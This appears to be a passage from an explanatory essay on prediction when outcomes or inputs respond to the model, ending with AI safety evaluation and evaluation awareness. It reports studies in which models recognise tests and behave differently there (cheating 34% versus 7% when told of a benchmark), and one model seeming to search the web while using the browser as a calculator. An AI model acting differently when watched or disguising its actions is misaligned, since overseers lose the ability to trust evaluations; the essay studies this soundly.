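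A more direct test is to deliberately give different predictions to different groups and compare the outcomes, as Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) do in *Actions Have Consequences*. For example, if each person responds to the prediction they see, and β is 0.5, then showing a prediction of 20 to a random half and 24 to the rest produces average outcomes of 20 and 22. With a standard deviation of 10, it takes about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level. If β is 0.05, it takes about 39,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl find regions where the available interventions are too few to detect an effect, and point out that more may be costly or unethical to obtain. They give palliative care as one example of a field where predictions may change outcomes.

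Ordinary records are a poor substitute because, if a model always gives the same prediction for the same features, its records contain no two people who had the same features but saw different predictions.

### Inputs that someone chooses

People may also respond to a model before it makes its prediction. In strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction, each person sees the classifier and picks the features that bring the largest benefit, net of the effort or money needed to change them. A loan applicant might open or close credit lines to look safer. In the standard version, these changes do not affect whether the applicant will repay. The distribution of Y given X therefore changes, so the old repayment rate among people with good scores no longer applies.

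An adversary goes further and searches for inputs that the model gets wrong, so the model's accuracy on randomly sampled cases does not predict its accuracy on his. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly sampled images, we can be 95% confident that its error rate in that population is below about 0.3%. But an adversary who finds one image that it gets wrong, which may be unlike anything in the population, can submit that image every time, making the error rate on his inputs 100%.

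A guarantee against chosen inputs has to limit what the adversary may do. Let A(x) be the set of inputs that he can produce from an original input x. The robust error of a classifier h is

E[max_{x′ ∈ A(X)} 1{h(x′) ≠ Y}]

where the term inside is 1 if some allowed change leads to a mistake and 0 otherwise. Unlike training against a single worst distribution, this lets every case have its own worst change.

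Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at least 60. Among 1,000 held-out applicants, it wrongly approves 20 who default and wrongly rejects 30 who would have repaid, an error of 5%. Another 40 defaulters score from 55 to 59. If defaulters can add up to 5 points to their scores, and nobody else does, the robust error is 9%, because all 40 could then be approved. This is the worst case, so the error cannot exceed 9% however the defaulters use those points and however much they know about the model.

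Exchangeability is still necessary, but only between the held-out and new cases as they were before anyone changed them. The share of held-out applicants for whom some allowed change leads to a mistake then estimates the share among new applicants. The 9% would no longer apply if news of an easy loan attracted more people who expect to default, or if applicants found a way to add 10 points. For images, nobody can try every allowed change, so a search that finds mistakes gives only a lower bound on the robust error. An upper bound requires a mathematical proof about the network.

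Guarding against inflated scores can also burden applicants who would repay. If the bank raises its cutoff to 65, the 40 defaulters can no longer reach it. But suppose 25 people who would repay have scores from 60 to 64. If they report honestly, the bank rejects them and its error is 7.5%. If they inflate their scores as well, the error returns to 5%, but they have had to game the system to get a loan. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that optimal rules that assume perfectly rational applicants impose more of this burden than rules based on many other assumptions about behaviour. The assumption of perfect rationality is also fragile, because stable points can disappear if even a small fraction of people do not act strategically.

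### AI tests as a sample of deployment

A laboratory that tests an AI model before release also uses old cases to predict new ones. If the model misbehaves in 1% of test tasks, the laboratory might expect it to misbehave in about 1% of tasks in real use. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a central assumption of testing is that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in deployment.

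One reason to doubt this is that testers write difficult or dangerous tasks on purpose, so the failure rate on those tasks is not an estimate of the rate among ordinary requests. Reweighting could correct for this if the test contained enough tasks of every kind users bring.

Evaluation awareness is a harder problem. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines it as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it classifies as tests and in 10% of all others. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, the measured rate is 1.1%. If it misclassifies only 5% of real tasks as tests, the rate in deployment is 9.6%. More tests of the same kind would only make the 1.1% estimate more precise.

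Even when test runs and real runs involve the same task, such as a coding job with a warning in it, the model's behaviour may not be exchangeable between them. The full input determines how the model behaves, apart from random sampling. But if every test contains some cue that real use lacks, no full input occurs in both, so reweighting the test runs cannot help.

### How often models recognise tests

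In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's recognition of evaluations rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Later measurements suggest that the problem has grown. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

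The figures depend on the method. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives only a lower bound, as *EvalDetectBench* points out, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* instead trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models, and in every model the classifiers separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not whether that information affects behaviour.

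To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic has an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states review each audit transcript, and a judge model scores how far awareness of a test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts had a high score for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect. A tester who knows only that 43% of runs were affected cannot tell whether the measured rate of misbehaviour is too low or too high.

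### Which way the error goes

Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and a small experiment supports this for one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single artificial environment.

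OpenAI found an error in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether agents respect warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Success was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

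A model's interpretation of the test's purpose seems to explain much of this. When its reasoning named the right objective, respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of runs, compared with 22.8% when its reasoning named resistance to malicious instructions planted in the task. These groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompt. Telling the model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective substantially raised the success rate, and stating an incorrect one substantially lowered it.

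The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Still, the two experiments together make any standard correction for evaluation awareness hard to defend. Test scores can remain useful for comparing models, however. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

### Drawing the tests from real use

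A random sample of real tasks would avoid both problems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues come close to this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They randomly sample ChatGPT conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour.

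In a check for evaluation awareness, GPT-5.2 had to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI had selected from real use were right for 7 of the 13. The simulation was also compared with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. It came closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no more accurate on average, largely because many rates had barely changed. Its worst forecast was for using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and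 the actual rate was 35.2.

The conversations in the sample come from people who were talking to the old model. In the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, the simulation estimates the new model's loss on D(old), but the laboratory wants its loss on D(new). After GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues measured part of this difference by repeating the simulation with conversations from the new model's users. The change in conversations mattered less than technical differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those technical differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues warn that these results may not hold for a model with very different abilities, which people might use for new purposes.

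For some tasks, there are no real uses to sample. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares tests with records of the UK AI Security Institute's own use of the coding tool Claude Code. It notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the setting.

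Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With it, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

A random sample of practical size is likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of containing none. That rate also applies only to ordinary users, and someone looking for the failure may find it much sooner.
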